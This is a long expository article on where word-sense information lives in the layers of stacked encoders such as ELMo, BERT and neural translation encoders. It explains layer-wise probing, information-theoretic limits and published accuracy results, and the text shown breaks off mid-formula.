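# How word meaning and context are spread across the layers of stacked encoders, and why probing studies disagree

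## What a layer-wise probe measures

An encoder is a neural network that reads a sentence and gives every word in it a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In a stacked encoder, each layer computes a new set of vectors from those of the layer below. A word in a twelve-layer network therefore has thirteen vectors, counting the one it starts with. For an ambiguous word such as "bank", the starting vector is the same whether the sentence concerns a river or a loan. In higher layers the vectors can differ, because the layers mix in information from the other words. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to find out at which layer the intended meaning becomes readable, mostly by training small classifiers, called probes, on one layer's vectors at a time. Their answers differ, partly because a probe's score depends on several things besides the network.

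### How a layer brings in the other words

The bottom layer is the embedding layer, or layer 0, which gives each word a vector without regard to its neighbours. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, a recurrent network with two layers that computes the layer-0 vector from the word's letters. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Transformer encoder of that name, which splits rarer words into pieces and adds up three vectors for each piece: one for the piece itself, one for its position, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. In BERT, "bank" as the third word and "bank" as the ninth therefore start from slightly different vectors, though neither vector contains any information about the surrounding words.

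Each layer above layer 0 produces a vector for each position, called a hidden state. Recurrent networks and Transformers compute hidden states differently.

A recurrent layer processes a sentence one word at a time. Its state at position $t$ depends on its state at $t-1$ and the input at $t$, so information about the first word must pass through nine updates to reach the tenth. A left-to-right layer has no access to later words, so a bidirectional network adds right-to-left layers. In ELMo the two directions form separate stacks. With $L$ layers in each direction, a word has $2L+1$ vectors: one context-free vector, $L$ from the forward stack and $L$ from the backward stack. Peters and colleagues concatenate the two states at each level, which leaves three vectors per word for ELMo. Each half of a concatenated vector still depends on only one side of the sentence. Other recurrent networks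 interleave the directions, so that a right-to-left layer reads the output of a left-to-right one and a single state can combine both sides from the second layer up.

Transformers drop the word-by-word pass. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed, each layer first applies self-attention. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. To update the word "bank", it takes the dot product of the query for "bank" with the key of every position, divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, and turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of all the values under those weights:

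$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Several attention operations, called heads, run in parallel. Attention is the only step that combines information from different words. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to their input vector.

A self-attention layer connects any two words in one step, however long the sentence, while in a recurrent layer the number of steps grows with the distance between them. The first layer of a Transformer encoder can therefore use the whole sentence to update the vector for a word such as "bank", but the vectors it combines are still context-free. Vectors that already contain some context are available only from the second layer onward.

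BERT comes in two sizes, one with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the other with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. In both, each position can attend to the text before and after it. GPT-style language models, called decoder-only models, use nearly the same machinery but block attention to later positions because their task is to predict the next word. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the state of such a model at a given position depends only on the text up to and including that position. In "the bank of the river", the state at "bank" therefore cannot reflect "river" at any layer, even though that word shows which kind of bank is meant.

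### Word senses and the tests for them

Dictionaries divide a word's uses into senses, and most work on English uses the senses in WordNet, a large lexical database. Peters and colleagues use "play" as an example. In GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors, the nearest neighbours of "play" include "game", "player" and "football". These neighbours span several parts of speech and tend to relate to sport. When they took ELMo's vector for "play" in a sentence about a Broadway production, the nearest match in a collection of annotated text was another sentence about actors and a successful play.

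Word sense disambiguation (WSD) tests this. The system is given a word in a sentence and a fixed list of the word's senses, and must pick the sense that human annotators chose. Always choosing the most common sense is crude but works surprisingly well. On the test suite that Peters and colleagues used, picking the first sense listed in WordNet scored 65.9 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision and recall. The two specialised systems they cite for comparison scored 69.9 and 70.1. A rule that ignores the sentence was therefore only about four points behind the best purpose-built systems of the day, so small differences between layers can matter a lot on this test.

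Translation offers another way to define senses, since an ambiguous German noun often has a different English translation for each meaning. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) uses a classifier that takes the vectors of a German noun and one candidate translation and predicts whether they match. The nouns in its German–English data have 2.4 senses on average.

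The Word-in-Context test (WiC), which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced in *WiC* (2018), uses no list of senses. The system sees a noun or verb in two contexts and decides whether the meaning is the same. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) gives the example of "Stream of consciousness" beside "Two streams of development run through American history", where the right answer is no. The sentences come from dictionary examples, and the makers left out pairs of WordNet senses that are very close, so the distinctions are coarser than in most WSD tests. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) stresses that the sense list in WSD sets how finely a word's meanings are divided, while a WiC system has to work this out for itself. The two tests can therefore rank systems, and presumably layers, differently. Their baselines also differ. Half of the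 WiC pairs have the answer yes, as *LMMS Reloaded* (2021) notes, so guessing scores 50%, and at layer 0 the two occurrences have practically the same vector unless the word's ending differs.

Semantic tagging is a related but looser task that labels every word in a sentence, ambiguous or not, with the kind of meaning it contributes, such as a negation, a quantity, or a person's name. Many words take the same tag wherever they occur, so a probe can get those right from the word alone.

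### The recipe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general scheme. An original model $f$, trained for a task such as translation, represents input $x$ at layer $l$ as the vector $f_l(x)$. A probe $g$ maps this vector to a property $z$, here the sense of the word.

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the experiment changes it.
2. Run sentences with known senses through it and save the target word's vector at every layer.
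3. Fit a separate probe for each layer on one part of the data.
4. Score each probe on the rest, and plot the score against the layer number. This plot is the layer curve.

The standard probe is linear. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed image classifiers with $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which multiplies a layer's vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, adds a constant vector $b$, and turns the results into a probability for each class. Only $W$ and $b$ are trained. A nearest-neighbour probe needs even less training. Peters and colleagues averaged ELMo's vectors for each word sense in SemCor, a text collection hand-labelled with WordNet senses, and then gave each test word the sense with the closest average. For words missing from SemCor, they used WordNet's first sense, so this most-frequent-sense rule supplies part of the score at every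 layer.

A probe's score means little without a baseline, and the natural baseline is the score at layer 0. Tang and colleagues explain that an ambiguous noun has a single embedding, so a classifier that sees only that embedding can at best learn which sense is most common. In their experiments, such classifiers got about 63% right for German–English and 69% for German–French. Any accuracy above that must come from the context. Studies also compare against networks with random weights, and Belinkov reports that probes decode a good deal even from those.

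There is more than one way to make the comparison with layer 0. The usual one subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, object that this penalises a layer for dropping what the baseline already had. Imagine a layer that encodes only the unusual uses of each word and leaves out the usual one. It would score below layer 0 although it holds exactly what layer 0 lacks. Their remedy gives the probe both vectors, the baseline $B$ and the layer's $\phi$, and subtracts the score of a probe that gets $B$ and a row of zeros:

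$$\text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;0])$$

Plain subtraction lowers every layer's score by the same amount without changing the curve's shape, whereas conditional probing can change it. When Hewitt and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, plain subtraction showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part layer 0 could not supply persisted much deeper.

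Scores from different studies need a further correction before they can be compared. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes placing every score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. In one of its experiments, on small Transformers that pool the results of statistical studies, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling fell too, and the share of the available range that the probe recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The floor and ceiling are the same at every layer of a single curve, so this rescaling cannot move a peak or turn a rise into a fall. It can change how large a rise looks, and it matters a good deal when comparing a WSD curve with a WiC curve.

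None of these corrections shows that the network uses what the probe finds. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of the method, because the probe and the network learn separately, and a property may be decodable from a layer without affecting the network's output.

### Information that is present and information that is easy to read

It is tempting to read a rising curve as information accumulating on its way up the stack. For a layer taken as a whole this is impossible. Let $Y$ be the sense of the word and $H^{(l)}$ all the hidden states of layer $l$ together. The next layer computes $H^{(l+1)}$ from $H^{(l)}$ and from nothing else. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, holds that computing on data cannot add information about something outside the data:

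$$I(Y; H^{(l+1)}) \le I(Y; H^{(l)})$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The representation of the whole sentence at layer 12 contains no more information about the sense of "bank" than the representation of the whole sentence at layer 0.

However, a probe for word meaning usually reads the vector at one position, and that vector can gain information from one layer to the next. The state of "bank" at layer $l+1$ is a function of all the states at layer $l$, so by the inequality it can hold no more information than the whole layer below, but it can hold more than the state of "bank" held at layer $l$. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) use this in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* to explain why information about a word drops and then recovers in the vector at its own position.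 A whole layer could not recover information it had lost, so they conclude that the extra information comes from the other words.

In a toy example, "bank" has two equally likely senses and occurs only in the phrases "river bank" and "savings bank", so the uncertainty about its sense is one bit. At layer 0 the vector of "bank" is the same in both phrases and holds 0 bits about the sense. The neighbour's vector holds the full bit, and so does the layer as a whole. Now suppose the vectors are $(0,1)$ for "bank", $(1,0)$ for "river" and $(-1,0)$ for "savings", and a simplified attention layer replaces the vector of "bank" with a weighted average that gives the neighbour a weight of 0.1. The result is $(0.1, 0.9)$ in "river bank" and $(-0.1, 0.9)$ in "savings bank". Because these differ, the vector of "bank" now holds 1 bit. The total for the layer is still 1 bit, since the information has only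 spread to a second position. If the context indicated the right sense only nine times in ten, for both senses alike, the vector could hold at most about 0.53 bits at any depth.

With a weight of 0.5 in place of 0.1 the two vectors would be $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The information is again exactly 1 bit. But the cosine similarity between the two uses of "bank" has dropped from about 0.98 to 0, and a probe with few examples, or with some noise in the vectors, would find the second pair far easier to tell apart. (Real cosines need care for another reason, anisotropy, the tendency of a layer's vectors to point in similar directions.)

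Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that BERT never produces the same vector twice for different sentences or positions, which is plausible when vectors are exact real numbers. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about any linguistic label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal nothing about the network, only about the language. Under the same assumption, even a single vector is enough to identify its sentence. If the assumption holds at every layer above the embeddings, the true amount of information about word sense is zero at layer 0, rises at layer 1 to all that the sentence holds, and stays the same at every later layer.

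Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only Transformers almost surely give different prompts different final-position states, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. In about 5 billion comparisons between prompts, they found no two identical states. If a probe fails on these states, missing information is not the cause. The theorem does not extend to bidirectional encoders, for which uniqueness remains a mild assumption. Their measurements also suggest that differences between states can be very small in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the smallest distance between any two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last, though some of that growth may only reflect longer vectors.

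The bends in a layer curve mostly reflect how easy the information is to read. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a hex dump of the image file. The dump holds at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person recognize the danger in time to run. They also found that probe error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of an untrained network. Those layers could not have added information about the digits, but they rearranged the pixels into a form that suited a linear classifier.

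Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn readability into a quantity. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for instance all linear classifiers. Let $E_X$ be the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $X$, and $E_0$ the lowest it can reach with no input. The usable information is the difference:

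$$I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = E_0 - E_X$$

If the probe family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality applies. With a restricted family, the inequality may not hold, and computation can create usable information, much as decryption makes a message useful to a reader who could not have broken the code. Hewitt and colleagues rely on this in their reply to Pimentel and colleagues. They argue that mutual information was never the right target for probing, because giving every sentence its own integer would match BERT in mutual information but be nearly useless in practice. Pimentel and colleagues had already urged the field to define ease of extraction. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) is one later attempt, which limits the amount of data a probe may learn from.

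Under this definition, the answer depends on the family of probes. Suppose that four equally common contexts leave the vector for "bank" at the corners of a square: $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ when it means the river, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ when it means money. The vector holds 1 bit about the sense, but no straight line separates the two senses. The linear classifier with the lowest log loss gives each sense a probability of one half every time, so the linearly usable information is 0. If the next layer adds a third number, the product of the first two, a linear probe can read the whole bit from its sign, and the probe's curve jumps between these layers. A probe with a hidden layer could have computed the product itself, so its curve would be flat. Two careful studies of the same network could therefore publish curves with different shapes and both be right about what they measured. A larger probe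 may also learn the task from its training examples, which is why *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed reporting selectivity, the score on real labels minus the score on random ones.

Theory therefore does not determine the shape of the curve for a single word. The published curves for word meaning fall roughly into three kinds. In the first, the score rises with every layer and is highest at or near the top. In the second, it jumps between the embedding layer and the first layer above it, then hardly changes. In the third, it peaks somewhere in the middle and declines towards the top.

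## The view that every layer adds to what a word's vector says about its meaning

The first view is that each layer of a stacked encoder adds information about a word's meaning, which is therefore best read from the layers at or near the top. The main evidence dates from 2017 to 2019 and comes from networks with two to sixteen layers. Much of it concerns translation systems, which have to choose between a word's senses to translate correctly.

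### How context builds up

From layer 2 on, the vectors that a layer combines already contain some context, so a word's vector can gain information that its neighbours' vectors got from their own neighbours. In the sentence "He left his line on the bank and went back for bait", "line" could mean a queue, a telephone connection or a fishing line, so its layer-0 vector does little to show which sense of "bank" is meant. It helps much more once it contains information from "bait".

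Suppose that one number in each vector measures how strongly the word points to fishing, and that it starts at 1 for "bait" and at 0 for "line" and "bank". In every layer, "line" keeps 0.8 of its own value and adds 0.2 of the value of "bait", and "bank" does the same with "line":

$$\text{bank}_{l+1} = 0.8\,\text{bank}_l + 0.2\,\text{line}_l$$

After layer 1, "line" is at 0.2 and "bank" is still at 0. Over the next five layers, "bank" rises to 0.04, 0.10, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.34. If "bank" drew on "bait" directly, it would reach 0.2 in the first layer and 0.36 in the second. Real text contains both direct and indirect clues, so this account predicts a big jump at layer 1, from words with an unambiguous clue nearby, and smaller gains in later layers, from words whose clues are themselves unclear at first. The architecture doesn't guarantee those later gains, because a layer can also learn to overwrite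 its input.

In a stacked bidirectional RNN, depth can also matter because each state draws on context from only one side of the word until the network combines the two directions, which can happen at the second layer at the earliest. ELMo keeps the two directions separate inside the network, so its second layer doesn't bring this gain.

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) tested how changing the context affects a word's vector. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went" in a sentence about going to London and in one about going prone. For each sense, they averaged BERT's vectors over all its occurrences, then measured how close the word's vector was to each of the two averages. Joining the two sentences with "and" moved the vector towards the wrong sense, on average, at every layer. At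 the last layer, the share of words closer to the wrong average rose from 2.43% to 8.23%.

The paper concludes that words absorb meaning indiscriminately from their neighbours. That seems too broad, because adding a random sentence made no difference to the word's vector. The vector did change when the added sentence used the same word in another sense, which suggests that the two occurrences influenced each other's vectors.

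### Ambiguous German nouns in translation encoders

The strongest result for this view comes from ContraWSD, a set of German sentences that each contain an ambiguous noun. Rios, Mascarell and Sennrich (2017), in *Improving Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Machine Translation with Sense Embeddings*, built it from existing translations by replacing the noun's translation with one for a different sense. For example, "Schlange" means either a snake or a queue, so a translation in which a traveller got in the line is paired with a wrong one in which the traveller got in the snake. They left out nouns whose gender reveals the sense, such as "Leiter", which means a leader or a ladder depending on the article. They also took up to 100 sentences per sense, so rare senses count for much more than in ordinary text, and always choosing the most common sense does about as well as guessing.

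Tang and colleagues trained an RNN and a Transformer for each of two language pairs, on 5.9 million sentence pairs for German–English and 2.1 million for German–French. Every encoder has six layers with vectors of 512 numbers. Each RNN encoder's six layers form three bidirectional levels, with odd-numbered layers running forwards and even-numbered layers running backwards.

From 7,359 German–English and 6,746 German–French sentences they produced 50,792 and 43,268 instances. Each instance pairs an ambiguous noun in its sentence with one candidate translation. The probe gets the noun's vector and the candidate's embedding side by side and judges the match with one hidden layer of 512 units. If the translation model splits a noun into pieces, the probe gets the sum of the pieces' vectors. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs with different random seeds:

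| Vector given to the probe | German–English, RNN | German–English, Transformer | German–French, RNN | German–French, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (layer 0) | 63.1 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 68.9 |
| Top encoder layer | 94.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Top forward and backward layers together | 96.8 | – | 95.7 | – |
| Top decoder layer | 97.5 | 98.3 | 95.1 | 96.9 |

The top encoder layer beats the embedding by 23 to 34 points. Accuracy rises consistently from layer to layer in the Transformers, and it also rises in the RNNs when the forward and backward layers are followed separately. Tang and colleagues say this conflicts with a 2018 study by Marvin and Koehn, who saw no advantage in higher layers but trained their probe on only 426 examples.

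Most of the gain comes in the first layer, as the fishing example would suggest. The other five layers together add only a few points.

Within each bidirectional level of the RNNs, the forward layer is more accurate than the backward one. Tang and colleagues suggest that the words before an ambiguous noun may hold more clues than the words after it. Accuracy rises with depth in each direction, but it zigzags when all six RNN layers are plotted in order.

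The gap also affects the comparison between architectures, because the RNN's top layer is a backward one, which is weaker than the forward layer it is paired with. Adding the forward layer's vector raises accuracy by 2.6 points for German–English and 4.0 for German–French. That brings the RNN to within half a point of the Transformer in one language pair and just past it in the other. But the combined vector is twice as long, so Tang and colleagues do not consider the comparison completely fair.

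Results from the decoder, which produces the translation, partly support this view. Its state when generating the noun's translation scores higher than the top encoder layer in all four models. (In the original conference version, Tang and colleagues had reported that the decoder's effect depended on the architecture.) But for the German–French RNN, the decoder scores 95.1, below the combined encoder vector's 95.7, so some of what the decoder seems to add there may only make up for the missing forward half.

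It is less clear whether a translation system makes good use of the sense information in its encoder. Rios and colleagues tested an earlier German–English system, which ranked the correct translation above every wrong one in only 71% of sentences. For senses that appeared at most 20 times in its training data, it did so in 31%. That was a different model, and one higher-ranked wrong translation counted as a failure, so the gap between 71% and the probe's results overstates how much sense information goes unused.

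### What the attention weights add

The attention weights seem at first to contradict the large gain at layer 1. In the first layer of the two Transformers, the highest attention weight is on the noun itself for 87% of the ambiguous nouns in German–English and 90% in German–French. From the second layer on, the weight on the noun itself drops sharply and the weight on the context rises. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018), in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, noticed a similar pattern in encoders for translation from English. More heads concentrate on the word itself in the first layer, and later layers shift towards the neighbouring words and the end of the sentence.

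The contradiction goes away if we distinguish the size of an attention weight from the amount of information it transfers. In the "river bank" example, a weight of 0.1 on the neighbour was enough to transfer the whole bit. Tang and colleagues also average the weights over eight heads, and the average can be high even if one head attends almost entirely to the context. On this reading, layer 1 picks up the easy clues with a low weight on context, while the higher layers put more weight on context but gain less from it because fewer uncertain cases are left.

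Compared with nouns in general, the ambiguous nouns give less weight to themselves in all layers. From the second layer on, their attention also has lower entropy, which means that it falls on fewer words. With $a_i$ for the weight on word $i$, the entropy is

$$E = -\sum_i a_i \log a_i$$

and it is low when a few words receive most of the weight. Roughly speaking, entropy first rises with depth and then falls. Tang and colleagues offer the explanation that the encoder first draws on the whole sentence and later focuses on the words that matter most.

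They also conclude that self-attention can detect ambiguous nouns. The averages are consistent with that, but the comparison does not control for frequency or typical position, which may also differ between ambiguous nouns and other nouns.

Later work by Gongbo Tang and co-authors supports the idea that meaning takes several steps to build. They found that translation models that read single characters need more layers to encode word senses than models that read larger pieces of text. A character model must assemble the word before it can use context to interpret it.

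### Could the probe have recognised the sentences?

It is unclear whether Tang and colleagues kept instances from the same sentence together when they split their data. They selected 5,000 instances at random for testing and another 5,000 for development, and trained on the rest. The German–English data contain about seven instances per sentence, with different candidate translations but the same noun vector. If the selection ignored which sentence an instance came from, nearly every test instance had at least one other from its sentence in the training data. Each of the six others had about a four-in-five chance of being in the training data, so the chance that none of them were is less than one in ten thousand.

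A probe could then learn that one particular vector goes with "snake", without learning anything general about how snakes and queues differ. Such memorising could not help a probe trained on the embeddings, because every "Schlange" has the same embedding. It could help a probe trained on the hidden states, which would make the jump at layer 1 look larger than it is. The slope above layer 1 might also change if vectors from different sentences lie further apart in higher layers, because they would be easier to memorise there.

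This flaw is possible but not established. Tang and colleagues do not describe how they handled instances from the same sentence, and they may have kept them together. A probe that had learned real differences in meaning would also score well. As a rough human comparison, the annotators that Rios and colleagues employed were right in about 96% of cases for English and 93% for French, in a sample of 100 to 150 sentences per language pair. The Transformers' top encoder layers reach 97.2 and 95.6. But the annotators had to find the right translation among all the candidates, while the probe judges one candidate at a time after training on thousands of examples of the same nouns.

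Noise in the labels is another limit. Rios, Müller and Sennrich later filtered the German–English set to reduce it in *The Word Sense Disambiguation Test Suite at WMT18*, so some of the original errors may come from the data rather than the encoder. Splitting the instances by sentence would be an easy way to settle whether the probe is recognising sentences. A control task that gives each sentence a random sense would also help, because a probe could predict the test labels only by recognising sentences.

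### Semantic tags in translation encoders

Semantic tagging extends the evidence from ambiguous nouns to every word in a text. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues, 2017) used 66 tags that capture differences part-of-speech tags usually miss. For example, "herself" gets one tag in "Sarah bought herself a book" and another in "Sarah herself bought a book". Spanish translates the two differently, so distinguishing them is useful for translation.

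They trained four-layer encoders on two million English sentences from United Nations documents, with Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian or Chinese as the target language. The encoders are LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that help them retain information over long distances. For comparison, they trained one more network of the same design, an autoencoder, to reproduce the English sentence. The probe has one hidden layer and sees only the vector of the word it has to tag. These are the accuracies:

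| Layer | Semantic tags, French target | Parts of speech, French target | Semantic tags, autoencoder | Semantic tags, bidirectional encoders | Parts of speech, bidirectional encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 84.5 | 91.3 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 83.2 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 82.9 | 91.9 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 92.5 | 82.1 | 91.9 | 92.8 |

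The first three columns show scores for encoders that process text only from left to right. The last two columns show scores for encoders that process text in both directions, averaged over the five foreign target languages.

With French as the target, layer 0 does about as well as giving each word its most frequent tag, which scores 82.0. Layer 1 adds six points. Accuracy then dips before recovering to end 0.6 points above layer 1. Arabic, Spanish and Russian show the same dip and recovery, while the Chinese encoder scores 87.7 at both layer 1 and layer 4. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) returned to these encoders in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* and found that layer 2 was significantly worse than layer 1 with all four of the foreign target languages they kept, and layer 4 significantly better. The top layer can fairly be called the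 best in these networks, but not every layer improves on the one below it.

The pattern for parts of speech is different, but less consistent than summaries of the study suggest. Accuracy is highest at layer 1 when the target language is Arabic, Russian or Chinese, but at layer 4 when it is Spanish or French. Belinkov and colleagues speculate that keeping grammatical categories in the upper layers is more useful when the target language is close to English. In the bidirectional encoders, average accuracy is highest at layer 1 for parts of speech and at layers 3 and 4 for semantic tags.

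In the 2017 study, reading context on both sides of a word improved scores more than adding layers did. At layer 1, the bidirectional encoders averaged 91.3 and the left-to-right encoders 87.8, a difference of 3.5 points. Going from layer 1 to layer 4 added 0.6 points in the bidirectional encoders, about a sixth as much.

The study also includes two-layer left-to-right encoders. Their top layer averages 88.7, compared with 88.2 for the top layer of the four-layer encoders. The top layer was the best in both, but the four-layer encoders did not produce a better vector.

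The case for depth looks stronger given which words benefit. The largest improvement from layer 1 to layer 4 is on tags for discourse relations, which describe how parts of a sentence connect. For example, the probe on layer 1 labels "after" as an ordinary preposition even when it introduces a whole clause ("after gunmen fired"). In another sentence, "and" joins two clauses, but the probe on layer 1 gives it the tag for joining single words. The probe on layer 4 gets both right. Belinkov and colleagues also checked the first three cases of "and" where layer 1 matched the annotation and layer 4 did not, and two were clear annotation errors.

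Layer 1 does better on words such as "must" and "not". These words are few and mostly unambiguous, so a probe can memorise them. Higher layers don't significantly improve results for names of people and places, although context seems a natural way to tell a person from an organisation. Belinkov and colleagues mention that many names were missing from the encoder's vocabulary.

Belinkov and colleagues (2019) found a similar division in a test of how two words in a sentence relate. Higher layers helped most with loose relations, such as the one between "works" and "glasses" in "He works without his glasses", and least with tight ones, such as the one between "about" and the number after it.

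Depth alone did not produce these gains. The autoencoder has the same four layers and was trained on the same English sentences, but its accuracy on semantic tags falls from 84.5 at layer 1 to 82.1 at layer 4. It copies sentences very well, scoring 96.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text. Copying a sentence requires preserving the words and their order, but not identifying which sense of a word the writer meant. Translation does require identifying the sense. A translation encoder can keep that information at the word's own position up to the top layer because, as Voita and colleagues point out, a translation system does not predict an output label from any single encoder state.

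Transformers trained to translate also show this rise if they have enough training data. Raganato and Tiedemann probed six-layer encoders trained to translate from English into seven languages. For English–Czech, with 51 million training sentences, the score on semantic tags rose from 84.0 at the first layer to 86.3 at the sixth. For English–Turkish, with about 206,000 sentences, it was 79.0 at the first layer and 78.7 at the sixth. By contrast, the English–Czech model's score on part-of-speech tags peaked at 93.2 in the third layer and fell to 87.1 in the sixth.

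Unlike the others, their probe has its own attention head and can draw on the states of all the words in the sentence. Because the probe reads the whole layer, and a whole layer cannot contain more information about the tags than the layer below it, the rise for Czech must mean that the same information became easier to use.

The probe also had to predict how many tags to produce. In the Czech model, it got the number wrong in 3% of the part-of-speech test sentences at the second layer and 19% at the sixth, and a missing or extra tag could shift the ones that follow. The late fall in part-of-speech scores may therefore be partly due to lost information about sentence length. On the shorter sentences of the semantic test, the probe's length errors stayed at 11 to 14% across the layers, so they cannot explain much of the rise in semantic scores.

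### The same order in language models

Language models are trained to predict words, which doesn't require choosing between translations, but several studies of the time found a similar order in their layers. ELMo's second layer scores 69.0 on WSD and its first layer 67.4. The second layer's vector is not better for every purpose, since the first layer scores higher on part-of-speech tagging, at 97.3 against 96.8.

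Peters and colleagues found the same pattern in CoVe, an LSTM encoder taken from a translation system. From its first layer to its second, its WSD score rises from 59.4 to 64.7 and its part-of-speech accuracy falls from 93.3 to 92.8. CoVe's WSD gain is larger than ELMo's 1.6 points, but ELMo's is better evidence because both its layers beat the first-sense baseline of 65.9 and neither of CoVe's does.

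Two layers are hardly enough to show a trend across depth. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared deeper language models of three designs: a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer Transformer and a sixteen-layer convolutional network. A convolutional layer combines each position with a few adjacent ones, in this case three earlier words, or three later ones in the backward half. Each layer therefore extends a vector's reach by three words, so the lower layers cannot use distant clues.

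Part-of-speech accuracy was highest in the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the Transformer and the third of the convolutional network. Accuracy at recovering the phrases of a sentence peaked in the same layers or higher ones. Accuracy at linking a pronoun to the noun it stands for peaked near the top in all three designs.

The pronoun test is informative because a word like "it" contains almost no information about what it refers to, so nearly everything useful in its vector must come from context. The test needs no trained probe. It subtracts the average vector of the surrounding phrase from the pronoun's vector, then picks the most similar noun among the earlier ones that agree in number. On 904 sentences, the best layers found the right noun 52 to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for choosing the first noun in the sentence that agrees in number and 64% for the best specialised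 system of the time.

These results support the view that information about meaning increases over many layers, but they do not quite support reading meaning from the last one. Peters and colleagues conclude that the topmost layers specialise in predicting words. When they let larger systems learn how much weight to give each layer, the highest weight always went to a layer below the top. None of their tests involved word senses directly.

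They also tested the bottom layer of these networks, layer 0, with analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to Norway". It solved 11.5% of them in the LSTM and 48.8% in the Transformer, while GloVe's context-free vectors solved 79.2%. All three networks compute layer 0 from a word's letters, and it mostly reflects spelling and word endings. In networks like these, the layers above presumably have to supply even the meaning a word has outside any sentence, so they have more to add than in a network that starts from a learned vector for every word.

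For BERT, the main support from this period comes from Coenen and colleagues. They repeated ELMo's nearest-neighbour test on the twelve-layer BERT and got an F1 score of 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. Their score was higher than any earlier result that they knew of, and they report that accuracy rose monotonically through the layers.

Their test, like the ELMo test, defaults to the most common sense for words missing from the annotated training text, which makes the differences between layers look smaller than they are. *LMMS Reloaded* later avoided this problem in its layer-by-layer tests of Transformer models by using only test words whose senses all occur in the annotated text.

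Coenen and colleagues also looked for a part of the vector that specifically represents word sense. They trained a matrix to bring uses of the same sense closer together and move different senses apart, then ran the nearest-neighbour test on the transformed vectors. At the last layer, the score rose only slightly, to 71.5, while a random matrix of the same size gave 70.5. With a trained matrix that reduced the vector from 768 numbers to 128, the score was still 71.2.

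The trained matrix helped the earlier layers much more than the last one. The earlier layers' vectors evidently already held information about sense that plain cosine similarity did not reveal, perhaps because grammar and other properties dominated the comparison. Some of BERT's rise across the layers therefore depends on the choice of probe. The upper layers arrange word senses so that plain cosine similarity can distinguish them, and a trained probe can recover part of the same information from the lower layers.

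## The view that layers above the first add little

If a trained probe can recover some of a word's sense from BERT's lower layers, the upper layers may mostly rearrange information that is already there. The second view goes further and holds that probe scores barely change above layer 1. Marvin and Koehn (2018), in *Exploring Word Sense Disambiguation Abilities of Neural Machine Translation Systems*, looked for better separation of word senses in deeper translation encoders and did not find it. Their experiment is too small to support the view on its own, but some larger experiments also show little gain after layer 1.

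### Four words in four translation systems

Marvin and Koehn trained four recurrent English–French systems on about 2.1 million sentence pairs. The systems differed only in the number of encoder layers, from one to four. They took 426 English sentences containing "right", "like", "last" or "case" and labelled the sense of the word by hand. "Like", for example, could express similarity, enjoyment or a request, or introduce speech, as in "We were like, what do we do?" They dropped 16 sentences in which the sense was unclear, leaving 410.

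For each sentence, the researchers extracted the ambiguous word's vector from the top encoder layer of each system. They hoped deeper encoders would separate the senses better, since each extra layer should add more context.

Their first test reduced the vectors to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. They treated all uses of a word in one sense as a cluster and scored the clusters with two indices. The Dunn index is

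$$D = \frac{\min_{i<j} d(i,j)}{\max_k d'(k)}$$

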